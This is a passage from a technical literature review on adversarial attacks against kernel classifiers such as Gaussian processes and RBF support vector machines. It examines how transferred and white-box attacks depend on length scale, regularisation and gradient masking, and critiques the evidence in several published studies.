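The figures from Demontis and colleagues closely fit this calculation, though they do not make it themselves. Two weakly regularised linear support vector machines have an alignment of 0.14, and two strongly regularised ones have an alignment of 0.88. The geometric mean predicts an alignment of 0.35 between the weak and strong versions, and the measured values are 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which is the surrogate. For the RBF pair, the prediction is 0.76 and the measured value is 0.75. An attacker facing the weakly regularised linear model therefore does better with a smooth surrogate than with a copy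 of the target's own type. At $\varepsilon=2$, attacks crafted on the smooth surrogate caused an 80% error rate, compared with 27% for those crafted on the copy.

The target's quirks help a white-box attacker by making its gradient larger, but in this calculation they don't help a transferred attack, because they lower the alignment by the same factor. Multiplying the alignment by the target's gradient size gives a transferred loss increase of $\varepsilon\|s\|^2/\|\hat g\|$, where $\hat g$ is the surrogate's gradient, and this doesn't depend on the target's quirks. The digit results roughly agree. At $\varepsilon=1$, moving from the strongly to the weakly regularised linear target raised the white-box error from 19% to 96%, while the error from attacks crafted on the smooth linear surrogate rose only from 14% to 28%. The rise in transferred error may reflect smaller margins.

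An attacker using a rough surrogate may also stop too early. For one digit, the smallest change that fooled the linear support vector machine was 0.45 with weak regularisation and 1.7 with strong. The smaller change exploits a weakness that other models may not share. In the main experiments the attacker always used the whole budget, but a search on a bumpy loss can still end on a nearby peak that the target's loss lacks.

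Averaging the gradients of several surrogates should help for the same reason, since their quirks partly cancel. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives an upper bound on the error of such attacks that tightens with more surrogates, simpler ones, and less dependence between them. Demontis and colleagues argue that strongly regularising a single model has a similar effect and takes less computation.

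### How a transferred attack can beat a white-box one

A white-box attacker who could search every permitted change would do at least as well as a transferred attack, because the search would include the transferred change. Real white-box attacks instead follow the target's gradient, which may not lead to the most effective change, so a transferred attack may do better.

If the curvature in the numerical example is $+8$ along the surrogate's direction but $-8$ along the target's own gradient, a one-step white-box attack raises the loss by $2.5-1=1.5$, while the transferred attack raises it by 2.5. Gradient masking can make the white-box attack fail more severely. In the two-point example with a length scale of 0.5, the target's own gradient at $x=3$ leads away from the boundary. With the straight-line surrogate $m(x)=x$, the attacker moves left instead, and a step of just over 3 flips the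 label.

Demontis and colleagues found that some transferred attacks beat white-box ones in their poisoning experiments, which they attribute to smoother surrogates leading the search to better optima. In their evasion experiments, no transferred attack caused a higher average error than the white-box attack on the same target. One likely reason is that, for nonlinear models, they also started the search from an input of the opposite class, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

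### Flat optima and later transfer bounds

Most of the later theory is about deep neural networks, so it applies to kernel classifiers only by analogy. Much of it concerns *flat optima*, which are adversarial examples whose neighbours also fool the surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) showed experimentally that such examples transfer better, but acknowledged that a theoretical explanation was missing.

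Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, supply a bound. They treat surrogates and targets as random draws from two distributions of models, and define the risk $\mathcal R$ of an adversarial example $\hat x$ as the degree to which it fails. With high probability,

$$\mathcal R_T(\hat x)\le \mathcal R_S(\hat x)+\Big[\max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\mathcal R_S(\hat x+e)-\mathcal R_S(\hat x)\Big]+\text{discrepancy}+\text{sampling error},$$

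where $\mathcal R_T$ is the expected risk on targets and $\mathcal R_S$ is the average over the attacker's surrogates. The bracket measures sharpness, meaning how much worse the attack can become within a distance $\rho$ of the example. The discrepancy term covers differences between surrogates and targets that matter for adversarial examples, and includes a small allowance for how well the attack works on the surrogates.

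The bound is more useful for designing attacks than as a guarantee. An attacker cannot compute the discrepancy without access to the targets. The sampling error also grows with the number of input features and shrinks only slowly with the number of surrogates. For a 784-pixel image, with $\rho$ equal to the attack budget, this error stays above 1 until the attacker has well over a hundred surrogates. Until then, the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1, because such a loss can never exceed 1.

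Flatness can also be misleading. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe small flat patches surrounded by steep slopes, which can arise where a loss function saturates. They therefore penalise both the largest change in loss near the example and the largest gradient there. A classifier with a short length scale has similar flat patches around its training points, but nobody seems to have tested their method on such a classifier.

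Robust networks provide another test of the idea that smooth surrogates are better. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, tends to make its gradients less erratic. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained networks are better surrogates than standard ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that attacks transfer better from robust networks to non-robust ones than the reverse. But a better surrogate cannot make up for a robust target. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, report that one of the strongest transferred attacks succeeded 87% of the time on a standard network but 2% of the time on an adversarially trained one. Using robust surrogates raised the success rate against robust targets by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the attacks they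 tried.

Gradient alignment also does not always predict how often attacks transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 networks modelled on the wiring of a fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. The average alignment was 0.14 among the fly models and −0.08 among ordinary networks of the same size. With a fixed perturbation budget, attacks transferred more often between fly models (61%) than between ordinary networks (50%), as the alignment would suggest. When each attack used only the smallest change that worked on its surrogate, attacks transferred less often between fly models (15%) than between ordinary networks (29%). The ordinary networks' 50% success rate is also hard to reconcile with the first-order formula, given their negative average alignment, although an average can hide large differences between inputs.

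Studies disagree most sharply about whether a smooth *target* is safer against transferred attacks. When the digit results of Demontis and colleagues at $\varepsilon=2$ are averaged over the ten surrogates, the strongly regularised target has the lower error in all five pairs, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, reach the opposite conclusion for neural networks trained on small colour photographs. They made targets less smooth by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under transferred attack from 0% to 48% but lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 83%.

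Zimmer and Karame's theory only partly supports this result. Higher curvature in the target, taken alone, raises their upper bound on transfer, so their argument holds only if the accompanying fall in gradient alignment outweighs that effect. *TRS* (2021) starts from similar bounds and recommends making models smooth while pushing their gradients apart. Zimmer and Karame also trained all ten surrogates with default settings, so lowering the target's learning rate made it less like the surrogates as well as less smooth. The gain may come from that mismatch. If so, an attacker who trained surrogates at the lower rate could undo some of it.

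## What happens when transferred attacks meet short and long length scales?

In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse and colleagues trained two Gaussian process classifiers for each task, one with a short length scale and one with a long one, and tested both on the same altered inputs, which they had crafted on other models. The classifier with the short length scale held up better against large one-step changes, and the other held up better against optimised attacks. The researchers had expected the long length scale to be safer. They concluded that changing the shape of the decision function mostly changes which attack succeeds.

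Their expectation rested on the kernel's gradient. If a long length scale makes the gradient smaller, an attacker should need a larger change to move the output by the same amount. The two-point example shows one gap in this argument, since both functions cross the boundary at nearly the same slope. A second gap is that a longer length scale doesn't always make the gradient smaller. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) argue in *Killing Three Birds with one Gaussian Process*, an earlier version of the preprint, that the gradient goes to infinity as the length scale goes to zero. This is true of the steepest point on a bump, but at any fixed distance from the training point the gradient goes to zero. Five units away, a bump with $\ell=8$ is over 3,000 times as steep as one with $\ell=1$.

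### The tasks and the two length scales

The tasks are all two-class problems: detecting malicious PDF files (the Hidost dataset), Android malware (Drebin), spam emails and forged banknotes, and telling apart pairs of digits, either handwritten (MNIST) or from photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

| Task | Training examples | Short $\ell$ | Accuracy | Long $\ell$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
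| PDF malware | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 1.9 | 99.6% |
| Android malware | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.9 | 94.8% |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7% | 5 | 90.2% |
| Banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| MNIST, 9 or 1 | 500 | 1 | 98.3% | 8 | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 500 | 1 | 93.4% | 8 | 97.1% |
| SVHN, 9 or 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.5% | 16 | 87.6% |
| SVHN, 1 or 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.7% | 16 | 88.7% |

Grosse and colleagues found these values by training classifiers at length scales from 0 to 151, in steps of 0.01 up to 2 and steps of 1 after that, and picking two with similar accuracy for each task. Matching accuracy is sensible because comparing a good classifier with a bad one would reveal little about shape.

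The short and long length scales don't always match closely in accuracy. On the 3s and 8s, the long one is 3.7 percentage points more accurate before any attack. The ratio of long to short also varies, from 2 on the house numbers to almost 17 on spam. The earlier version's text gives the spam length scales as 0.5 and 2, but its table gives 0.3 and 5. The study also covers Android malware, but the plot of evasion results omits it.

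### The attacks and the results

Grosse and colleagues crafted the examples on deep neural networks, a linear support vector machine and a substitute Gaussian process classifier. They used saliency attacks, Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, and the fast gradient sign method with six budgets between 0.001 and 0.4. For each attack and task, they plotted the difference in accuracy between the two classifiers.

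In their reading of the plot, the short length scale generally labels more of the altered inputs correctly, most clearly for one-step attacks with a budget above 0.01. The long length scale does better against optimised attacks such as $L_2$ and, according to the earlier version, against some of the saliency attacks.

The attacks being compared differ in several ways at once. The one-step attacks change every feature and can move an input far. On a digit image, a budget of 0.4 allows a Euclidean change of 11.2. The $L_2$ attack takes many steps, uses a different norm, and searches for the smallest change that works. If the ranking of the length scales flips between the two, the cause could therefore be the optimisation, the norm or the size of the change. A many-step $L_\infty$ attack with the same budgets would have separated the effect of optimisation from that of size. Carlini and Wagner's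 $L_\infty$ attack comes closest, but it minimises the change and so doesn't hold the size fixed.

### Overshooting and uneven boundaries

Grosse and colleagues explain this using the two-moons data, where the classifier with the long length scale is confident in areas without training data. A large one-step change can overshoot the boundary and land in such an area, where this classifier confidently gives the wrong label. An optimised attack stays near the data and searches for places where the boundary is close. A short length scale produces a less even boundary, with more of these places.

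The two-point example supports only part of the overshooting explanation. Suppose an attacker starts at $+1$ and steps 4 units left to $-3$. The score there is $-1.20$ for $\ell=2$ and $-0.0003$ for $\ell=0.5$. The classifier with the long length scale is far more confident, but both assign the label $-1$, so the attack succeeds against both.

This holds for more than two points. Expanding the squared distance in the RBF kernel gives the score after any change $\delta$:

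$$m(x+\delta)=e^{-\|\delta\|^2/2\ell^2}\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)\,e^{\delta^\top(x_i-x)/\ell^2}.$$

The factor in front of the sum describes how the score fades as the input moves away. It is always positive and the same for every training point, so it can shrink the score but never change its sign. Only the exponential inside the sum can flip the label, by giving more weight to training points that lie in the direction of the step. Overshooting can therefore explain why a short length scale helps a classifier that may decline to answer, but not why it would help one that must always choose a label, at least in exact arithmetic.

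The uneven boundary is easier to reproduce. One example has training points at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, and uses the regression mean with a noise variance of 0.5 as the score. At $\ell=0.5$, the score at the middle point is $-0.60$, and the region classified as $-1$ begins 0.48 from the point at 1. At $\ell=2$, the score at the middle point is $+0.21$, so there is no such region. An attacker starting at 1 therefore has a nearby target only at the shorter length scale.

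But the attacker has to know that the island is there. A white-box attacker knows this, whereas an attacker who works on a surrogate finds the surrogate's islands, which will match the target's only if the surrogate has fitted the same stray points. This explanation therefore applies to transferred attacks only if the attacker has the target's training data, or something very close to it.

In *Killing Three Birds*, the attacker knows the features and the task but not the model. In the conference paper and the matching version of the preprint, the attacker doesn't know the training data either. If that description is right, it is hard to see how the transferred $L_2$ attacks could have exploited the target's own irregularities.

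Gradient alignment could also explain the one-step results. At a very short length scale, the nearest training point dominates the sum, so a step flips the label only if it makes a training point of the other class the nearest. A step computed on a smooth surrogate may not do this. With a long length scale, many training points contribute, and the target's gradient is more likely to agree with that of a linear or lightly curved surrogate. The short length scale would then be safer because the transferred step points in the wrong direction. Checking this would require separate results for each surrogate and the length scale of the substitute Gaussian process, neither of which Grosse and colleagues report.

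### Problems with the evidence

The most awkward problem is that the conference paper explains its main plot in two opposite ways. According to the text, a value above zero means that the short length scale did better, but according to the caption, and the caption in the earlier version, it means that the long one did. The stated conclusion is the same throughout, which is some reassurance, but if Grosse and colleagues drew it from the wrong reading of the plot, the finding reverses.

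The kernel formula in the preprint has the length scale in the numerator, which looks like a misprint. Using it would swap the meanings of "short" and "long", but the accuracy figures suggest that the experiments didn't use it. When the classifier may decline any input with a score of zero, its accuracy on Android malware is only 54.4% at $\ell=0.5$, compared with 94.8% at $\ell=1.9$. Many apps must therefore be too far from every training point to be influenced by any of them at $\ell=0.5$, which makes 0.5 the local setting, as intended.

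A plot of differences also doesn't show how accurate either classifier was. A gap of 10 points could mean 95% against 85%, where both do fairly well, or 15% against 5%, where both have failed. The claim that some attack always gets through is about the accuracies themselves.

Grosse and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for the evasion experiment, and the conference paper doesn't give the number of altered inputs used to compute each value. With 500 inputs and accuracies near 50%, the difference between two classifiers would have a standard error of about 3 points, if their mistakes are independent. This estimate excludes variation from the choice of training set, which may be larger. Grosse and colleagues knew that this choice could matter, because they dropped a credit-card dataset on which accuracy varied by 10% depending on the split between training and test data.

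Finally, they ran no white-box attacks on the same pairs of classifiers. Without this comparison, a low success rate could mean that the target is robust or just that the surrogate is a poor guide to it. For direct attacks on Gaussian processes, they cite *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018), which studies uncertainty rather than length scale.

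### Absolute figures from an earlier study

Much the same team reported some of the missing levels in an earlier study, *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017). They attacked a Gaussian process classifier directly and through surrogates, using many of the same attacks and tasks, but didn't compare length scales. The figures below are the classifier's accuracy on the altered inputs.

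| Task (clean accuracy) | Attack crafted on | One-step, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | One-step, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | One-step, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | Optimised $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8 (94%) | the target itself | 93% | 94% | 50% | not run |
| 3 or 8 (94%) | a neural network | 93% | 89% | 49% | 54% |
| 9 or 1 (99.6%) | the target itself | 91% | 51% | 51% | not run |
| 9 or 1 (99.6%) | a neural network | 99% | 93% | 41% | 99.8% |
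| Spam (93%) | the target itself | 35% | 35% | 35% | not run |
| Spam (93%) | a neural network | 7% | 6% | 6% | 72% |

On the digits, one-step attacks from a neural network barely work until the budget is large. On spam, they do much more damage than the white-box attack, which is a reason to doubt the white-box attack. The algorithm printed in the paper adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f)$ to every input, whatever its class. This always raises the score, so inputs that already have a positive score move deeper into the correct class. If the code did the same, the attack could fool only one of the two classes, which would explain why accuracy levels off at 35% on spam and 51% on the 9s and 1s. A white-box attack that accounted for class would probably have done better.

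The results for the 3s and 8s suggest that a short length scale might look robust merely because the latent mean becomes too small to affect the predicted label. Before any attack, its average size on these images was only about $10^{-8}$, as one would expect if most images lay many length scales from the training data. Under the one-step attack from the neural network, it fell to about $10^{-11}$ at $\varepsilon=0.2$, $10^{-15}$ at 0.3 and $10^{-21}$ at 0.4. Accuracy fell from 89% to 65% and then 49%. In standard double precision, a probability that differs from one half by much less than $10^{-16}$ is rounded to one half. At the largest budget, the classifier was therefore probably giving almost every image the same default label. The final accuracy, 49.1%, is also the share of 8s among the 3s and 8s in the MNIST test set.

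The Gaussian process's answers on the altered images were probably worthless, since it was right about half the time only by default. It still appears 31 points more robust than a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which classified 18% of the same images correctly.

The same thing could have happened in the length-scale experiment. If a one-step attack with $\varepsilon=0.4$ moves every pixel of a digit by the full amount, the fading factor in the formula above is about $6\times10^{-28}$ at $\ell=1$ and 0.38 at $\ell=8$. The score at $\ell=1$ would almost certainly be lost to rounding error, while the score at $\ell=8$ would not be and could be confidently wrong. Grosse and colleagues mention something similar for the PDF malware, where the forced label happened to favour the larger class. Rounding is a less likely explanation at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where the factor at $\ell=1$ is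 still about 0.02.

The attacks crafted on a linear support vector machine in the 2017 study look wrong. On the 3s and 8s, a budget of 0.001 cut the accuracy of all six target models to about 48%, and raising the budget to 0.4 made almost no difference. On spam, accuracy rose to 100% as the budget grew. An error in the labels or in the sign of the step would produce patterns like these. The later study also used a linear support vector machine as a surrogate and drew on the team's earlier code, but it is unknown whether any such error carried over.

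### Gaussian processes on top of neural networks

*Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) provides the best independent check on how well these attacks transfer. Bradshaw and his colleagues replaced the last layer of a convolutional network with an RBF-kernel Gaussian process and trained the two parts together. They compared this hybrid with an ordinary network on all ten MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

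On the digits, one-step examples crafted on the ordinary network harmed the hybrid less than they harmed the ordinary network, and about as much as they harmed a deeper one. However, they harmed the hybrid more than one-step examples crafted on the hybrid itself, which is a sign of gradient masking. Bradshaw and colleagues' explanation, which also appears in the two-point example, is that moving away from a region of high confidence does not necessarily bring the input closer to another class. On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack was more effective against the hybrid, and examples transferred poorly in both directions.

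Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack hardly transferred at all.

| Dataset | Attack crafted on | Error of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary network | 0.9% (hybrid) |
| MNIST | hybrid | 3.1% (ordinary network) |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary network | 1.2% (hybrid) |
| CIFAR-10 | hybrid | 1.6% (ordinary network) |

The hybrid's error on unaltered MNIST digits was 0.7%, so the transferred attack added almost nothing to it. When used directly on the hybrid, the attack failed to find an adversarial example for 381 of 1,000 digits and 207 of 1,000 photographs, but it never failed on the ordinary networks. Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings and caution that tuning might make it more effective. The table's figures cover only attacks that succeeded on the model they were crafted on.

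An attack that stops just past the surrogate's boundary should transfer poorly, which makes the Grosse team's $L_2$ results harder to interpret. In their 2017 study, $L_2$ examples crafted on one type of network cut accuracy on the 3s and 8s to between 52.6% and 53.4% on all six target models. Genuine adversarial examples close to a boundary should fool some models more often than others. Results this uniform and this close to chance may come from a fault in how the images passed between programs. Two-class tasks might be easier to attack than ten-class ones, but that would not explain why six different models had almost the same accuracy.

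The evidence in favour of long length scales comes largely from the $L_2$ attack. If its examples transfer as poorly as Bradshaw and colleagues found, the two length scales should score almost the same against it, and much of any remaining gap would reflect their difference in clean accuracy. On the 3s and 8s, that difference alone would put the long length scale ahead by 3.7 points.

### Does changing the shape only change which attack works?

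The experiment by Grosse and colleagues supports the claim that the ranking of two length scales may depend on the attack. Their own conclusion is stronger, that making the classifier robust to one attack amounts to letting a different norm or algorithm succeed. The weaker claim is still useful, because someone who tested only one-step attacks might choose a short length scale for the wrong reason.

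The stronger claim would require each length scale to fail badly against some attack, and differences in accuracy cannot show this. The trade-off between the two length scales is also not clearly even. The short one did better on average, and a summary table in a later version of the preprint lists the long one as vulnerable to evasion and the short one as benefiting somewhat from rejection.

Two length scales per task are also too few to rule out a good compromise. On MNIST, a classifier at $\ell=3$, between the tested values of 1 and 8, might resist both kinds of attack reasonably well. Grosse and colleagues trained classifiers throughout this range when choosing their two values, but for the intermediate ones they report only accuracy and rejection on unaltered data.

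Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Bradshaw and colleagues did not vary the length scale, and in their hybrid it applies to features the network has learned, so it has no simple meaning in terms of pixels. Yadav and colleagues varied it for kernel classifiers trained on much larger image datasets, but used white-box and query-based attacks rather than transferred ones.

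## Which length scale resists white-box attacks better?

Grosse and colleagues did not run white-box attacks on their pairs of classifiers. Researchers who have run such attacks on other kernel classifiers disagree about which length scale resists them better. Some argue that smoother, more heavily regularised models are harder to fool because their gradients are smaller. Others argue that a short length scale protects better, but much of the evidence for this comes from attacks that follow the gradient, and a short length scale can make the gradient point the wrong way.

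### The case for smoother models

If a decision function is never steeper than some value $L$ near an input, the boundary is at least the input's score divided by $L$ away. Reducing the steepness therefore helps the defender, as long as the scores don't shrink just as much. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the steepness is the same everywhere, and the worst change within a budget of $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by

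$$\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|\ \ (L_\infty),\qquad \varepsilon\,\|w\|_2\ \ (L_2),\qquad \varepsilon\max_j|w_j|\ \ (L_1).$$

A defender who expects one kind of attack can penalise the matching quantity during training. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) build on this link between robustness and regularisation in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*. They report that a regulariser suited to the attack can drastically improve a linear classifier's security, and they support their analysis with tests on spam and PDF malware. This is consistent with the white-box results of Demontis and colleagues, in which strong regularisation helped in every pair of models.

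For nonlinear kernel machines, Russu and colleagues find that the choice of kernel is crucial and that adjusting some kernel parameters helps further, because the decision function then encloses the legitimate data more closely. Enclosing the data requires a kernel whose influence fades with distance. As the length scale grows very long, the decision function in the two-point example approaches a straight line, which can't enclose the data. Russu and colleagues don't claim that a longer length scale is safer, and their finding is at least as compatible with a moderate length scale as with a long one.

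Research on neural networks provides some indirect support for smoothness. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated the curvature of decision boundaries and found it much lower in image classifiers trained for robustness than in standard ones. However, this doesn't show that flattening a boundary would make a classifier robust.

### The case for short length scales

*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) tests attacks on support vector machines that use an RBF kernel. The kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, so the length scale is $1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$, which shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. The attacker repeatedly moves an image down the gradient of the score and succeeds if the label flips within 30 steps. The table gives the results for handwritten 3s and 4s, with $\gamma$ converted to a length scale.

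| $\gamma$ | Length scale | Clean accuracy | 3s relabelled as 4 | 4s relabelled as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 3.8 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The attack goes from always working to almost never working, while clean accuracy barely changes. The range is also close to that between 1 and 8, the two length scales Grosse and colleagues used for digits. For some pairs of digits, the drop is abrupt. When the attacker tries to turn 1s into 2s, for example, success falls from 90% at a length scale of 2.2 to 36% at 2.0.

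Han and Rubinstein call this a phase transition. It persists when they limit the change to 0.3 per pixel and 39.2 in total, although the attack is then weaker at every length scale. Under these limits, 3s become 4s 34.5% of the time at a length scale of 7.1 and 12.5% at 2.0. On spam, the share of messages that get past the filter falls from 42% to 13% as the length scale drops from 1.6 to 0.07. They conclude that carefully reducing the length scale can protect a classifier against gradient descent without making it less accurate, though reducing it beyond the threshold adds little further protection.

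### How a short length scale hides the boundary

To see why the attack fails, split the decision function of a Gaussian process into the part $P$ that comes from training points with positive weights and the part $N$ that comes from those with negative weights, so that $m=P-N$ and both parts are positive. The input gradient is then

$$\nabla m=\frac{1}{\ell^2}\big[P\,(c_P-x)-N\,(c_N-x)\big].$$

Here $c_P$ is an average of the training points whose weights are positive, with each point counted in proportion to its contribution to the score at $x$. $c_N$ is the same kind of average for the points whose weights are negative.

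If the attacker starts from an input with a positive label and $P$ is much larger than $N$, the second term hardly matters, and the direction of steepest descent is directly away from $c_P$, regardless of where the other class is. In the two-point example, $P/N$ equals $e^{2x/\ell^2}$. At the training point $+1$, this is 1.6 for $\ell=2$ but about 3,000 for $\ell=0.5$.

This is gradient masking, and it hinders attacks mainly through the gradient's direction, not its size. A tiny gradient does little to hinder an attack that uses only the gradient's sign or rescales every step, unless the computer rounds it to zero. Han and Rubinstein show this on a dataset with two features. They train two classifiers, one with a length scale ten times the other's, and both label every test point correctly. Starting from the same two points, the attacker soon reaches the boundary of the classifier with the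 longer length scale. On the other, the attacker either moves away from the boundary or needs many more steps.

They also propose predicting whether an attack will succeed by measuring the share of support vectors (training points with nonzero weights) that have a support vector of the opposite class within $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$, about 2.8 length scales. The attack tends to fail when this share is low. For 1s turned into 2s at $\gamma=0.125$, the share is 35.0% and the attack succeeds 36.3% of the time. The match is sometimes much worse, and for the 0s in USPS, a second set of digits, the share is 100% but the attack succeeds 25% of the time. They infer that keeping the classes' support vectors apart makes a model more secure. But the formula above suggests the attack may fail without the model being more secure, because $N$ is negligible when the other class is many length scales away, and the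 gradient then cannot point towards it.

A white-box attacker knows the weights and can get around this by following the ratio of the two parts instead of their difference:

$$\nabla\log\frac{P}{N}=\frac{c_P-c_N}{\ell^2}.$$

The label flips when the ratio falls below 1, so the boundary is the same, but moving downhill now leads from one class towards the other. The factor that made the whole score fade with distance has cancelled. In the two-point example, $\log(P/N)$ is the straight line $2x/\ell^2$. Dividing its value at $+1$ by its slope gives the true distance to the boundary, 1, at either length scale. The same calculation with the original score and $\ell=0.5$ gave 372.

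For more than two classes, Han and Rubinstein use a similar attack that follows the gradient of the ratio between the two highest class scores. It doesn't work with two classes because the scores in their formulation are negatives of each other, so the ratio never changes. On all ten MNIST digits at a length scale of 1, the ordinary gradient attack succeeded about 24% of the time and the ratio attack 100% of the time. The ratio attack always succeeded at the length scales they tried, from 7.1 down to 0.22.

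This is strong evidence that the apparent protection on MNIST came from a weakness in the attack. The evidence from USPS is less complete, since the ratio attack raised the success rate from 38% to 71%. The second-highest score was always negative on USPS, which makes the ratio a poor guide, so the remaining 29% of images may be hard to attack or may need a better attack.

However, success within 30 steps doesn't show how far away the boundary is. The ratio attack changed an image by a total of about 18 on the classifier with a length scale of 1, compared with 19 to 21 on a linear support vector machine. The short length scale therefore offered no more resistance than a linear model. With a length scale of 3.2, the ordinary attack changed the image by a total of about 40 when it succeeded. This could mean that the smoother classifier's boundary is further away, or that the ordinary attack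 changes the image more than necessary. Han and Rubinstein don't report the change that the ratio attack needs at that length scale, which would show which explanation is right.

### Kernel machines and neural networks

Yadav and colleagues ran a much larger set of white-box attacks in 2026. Their image datasets include FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters), QMNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They trained kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and kernel support vector machines, using the Gaussian (RBF) kernel and the Laplacian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|/\ell}$. For comparison, they trained fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. For each type of model, they chose the settings with the highest clean accuracy on validation data.

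Yadav and colleagues attacked each model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoPGD, a variant that adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. Their version of AutoPGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. It is the only attack they used from AutoAttack, which Sun notes is an ensemble of white-box and query-based attacks.

They conclude that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks. On FashionMNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Laplacian ridge regression kept 66% accuracy, while LeNet kept 27% and WideResNet almost none. On KMNIST, however, the ranking depends on the budget.

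| Model (KMNIST) | Clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| LeNet | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |

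At 8/255, both networks do better than every kernel machine in the table. By 20/255 the three Laplacian models lead, and at 40/255 nearly every model has failed.

The striking exception is Gaussian logistic regression, which kept 73.4% at 40/255, compared with 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression. It also beat two adversarially trained networks, which kept 28.0% and 20.1%, although those had trained against a budget of only 16/255. (For the Gaussian support vector machine, the text of the paper gives 16.2% at this budget, but its table gives 3.9%.)

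The length scale alone is unlikely to explain a 61-point gap. Both models sum Gaussian bumps, but their weights come from different losses and training procedures. Yadav and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty for one and the learning rate for the other, and searched different ranges of length scales. Logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models, so it may have fitted the data less closely. If so, its robustness could come from regularisation.

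The advantage of kernel machines is also less consistent outside images. Yadav and colleagues tested attacks on a phishing dataset and required altered inputs to remain valid. At the smallest attack budget, ridge regression kept 31% accuracy, a neural network kept 42%, and a kernel machine that also learns which features matter kept 64%. On census data, the neural network was clearly the most robust. These results matter for malware and spam filters, whose inputs resemble these datasets more than photographs.

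### Length scale, ridge and smoothness, one at a time

The main comparison can't isolate the effect of the length scale, because each model has its own. Yadav and colleagues ran separate experiments on ridge regression in which they held the ridge penalty fixed and varied only the length scale. With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attack, but often somewhat lower clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and depended on the dataset. Their summary that a lower length scale increases robustness therefore fits the Laplacian results better than those for the Gaussian kernel, which Grosse and colleagues used.

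The benefit of a very strong ridge penalty also depended on the dataset. With the Laplacian kernel, the penalty helped on clothing, characters and digits, but not consistently on SVHN.

They also varied the smoothness parameter $\nu$ of the Matérn family, which runs from the Laplacian kernel at $\nu=\tfrac12$ to the Gaussian as $\nu$ goes to infinity. Rougher kernels were more robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but FashionMNIST showed no clear pattern. However, lowering $\nu$ at a fixed length scale also gives the kernel a much longer tail. At a distance of five length scales, the Laplacian similarity is 0.007 and the Gaussian similarity is 0.000004. The ordering also doesn't carry over to logistic regression, where the Gaussian version was more robust on KMNIST by about 61 points.

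The Laplacian result is slightly harder to dismiss as masking, because a Laplacian bump is steepest at its training point, where a Gaussian bump is flat. In the two-point example with a Laplacian kernel and $\ell=0.5$, the slope just inside $+1$ is about 2.1, so the attacker would guess that the boundary is 0.48 away. This guess is too short, but much closer to the true distance than 372. Beyond the training point, however, the score still fades with distance, and following the gradient again leads away from the boundary. Yadav and colleagues used only projected gradient descent in these experiments, so their results provide no separate check on whether a short length scale misled the attack.

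### What the query-based check can rule out

For their main models, Yadav and colleagues did look for masking, using a query-based attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). The attacker doesn't use the model's own gradient. They pick a random vector $\Delta$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, query the model on both sides of the current input, and estimate the gradient of the loss from the difference:

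$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+a\Delta)-L(x-a\Delta)}{2a}\,\Delta.$$

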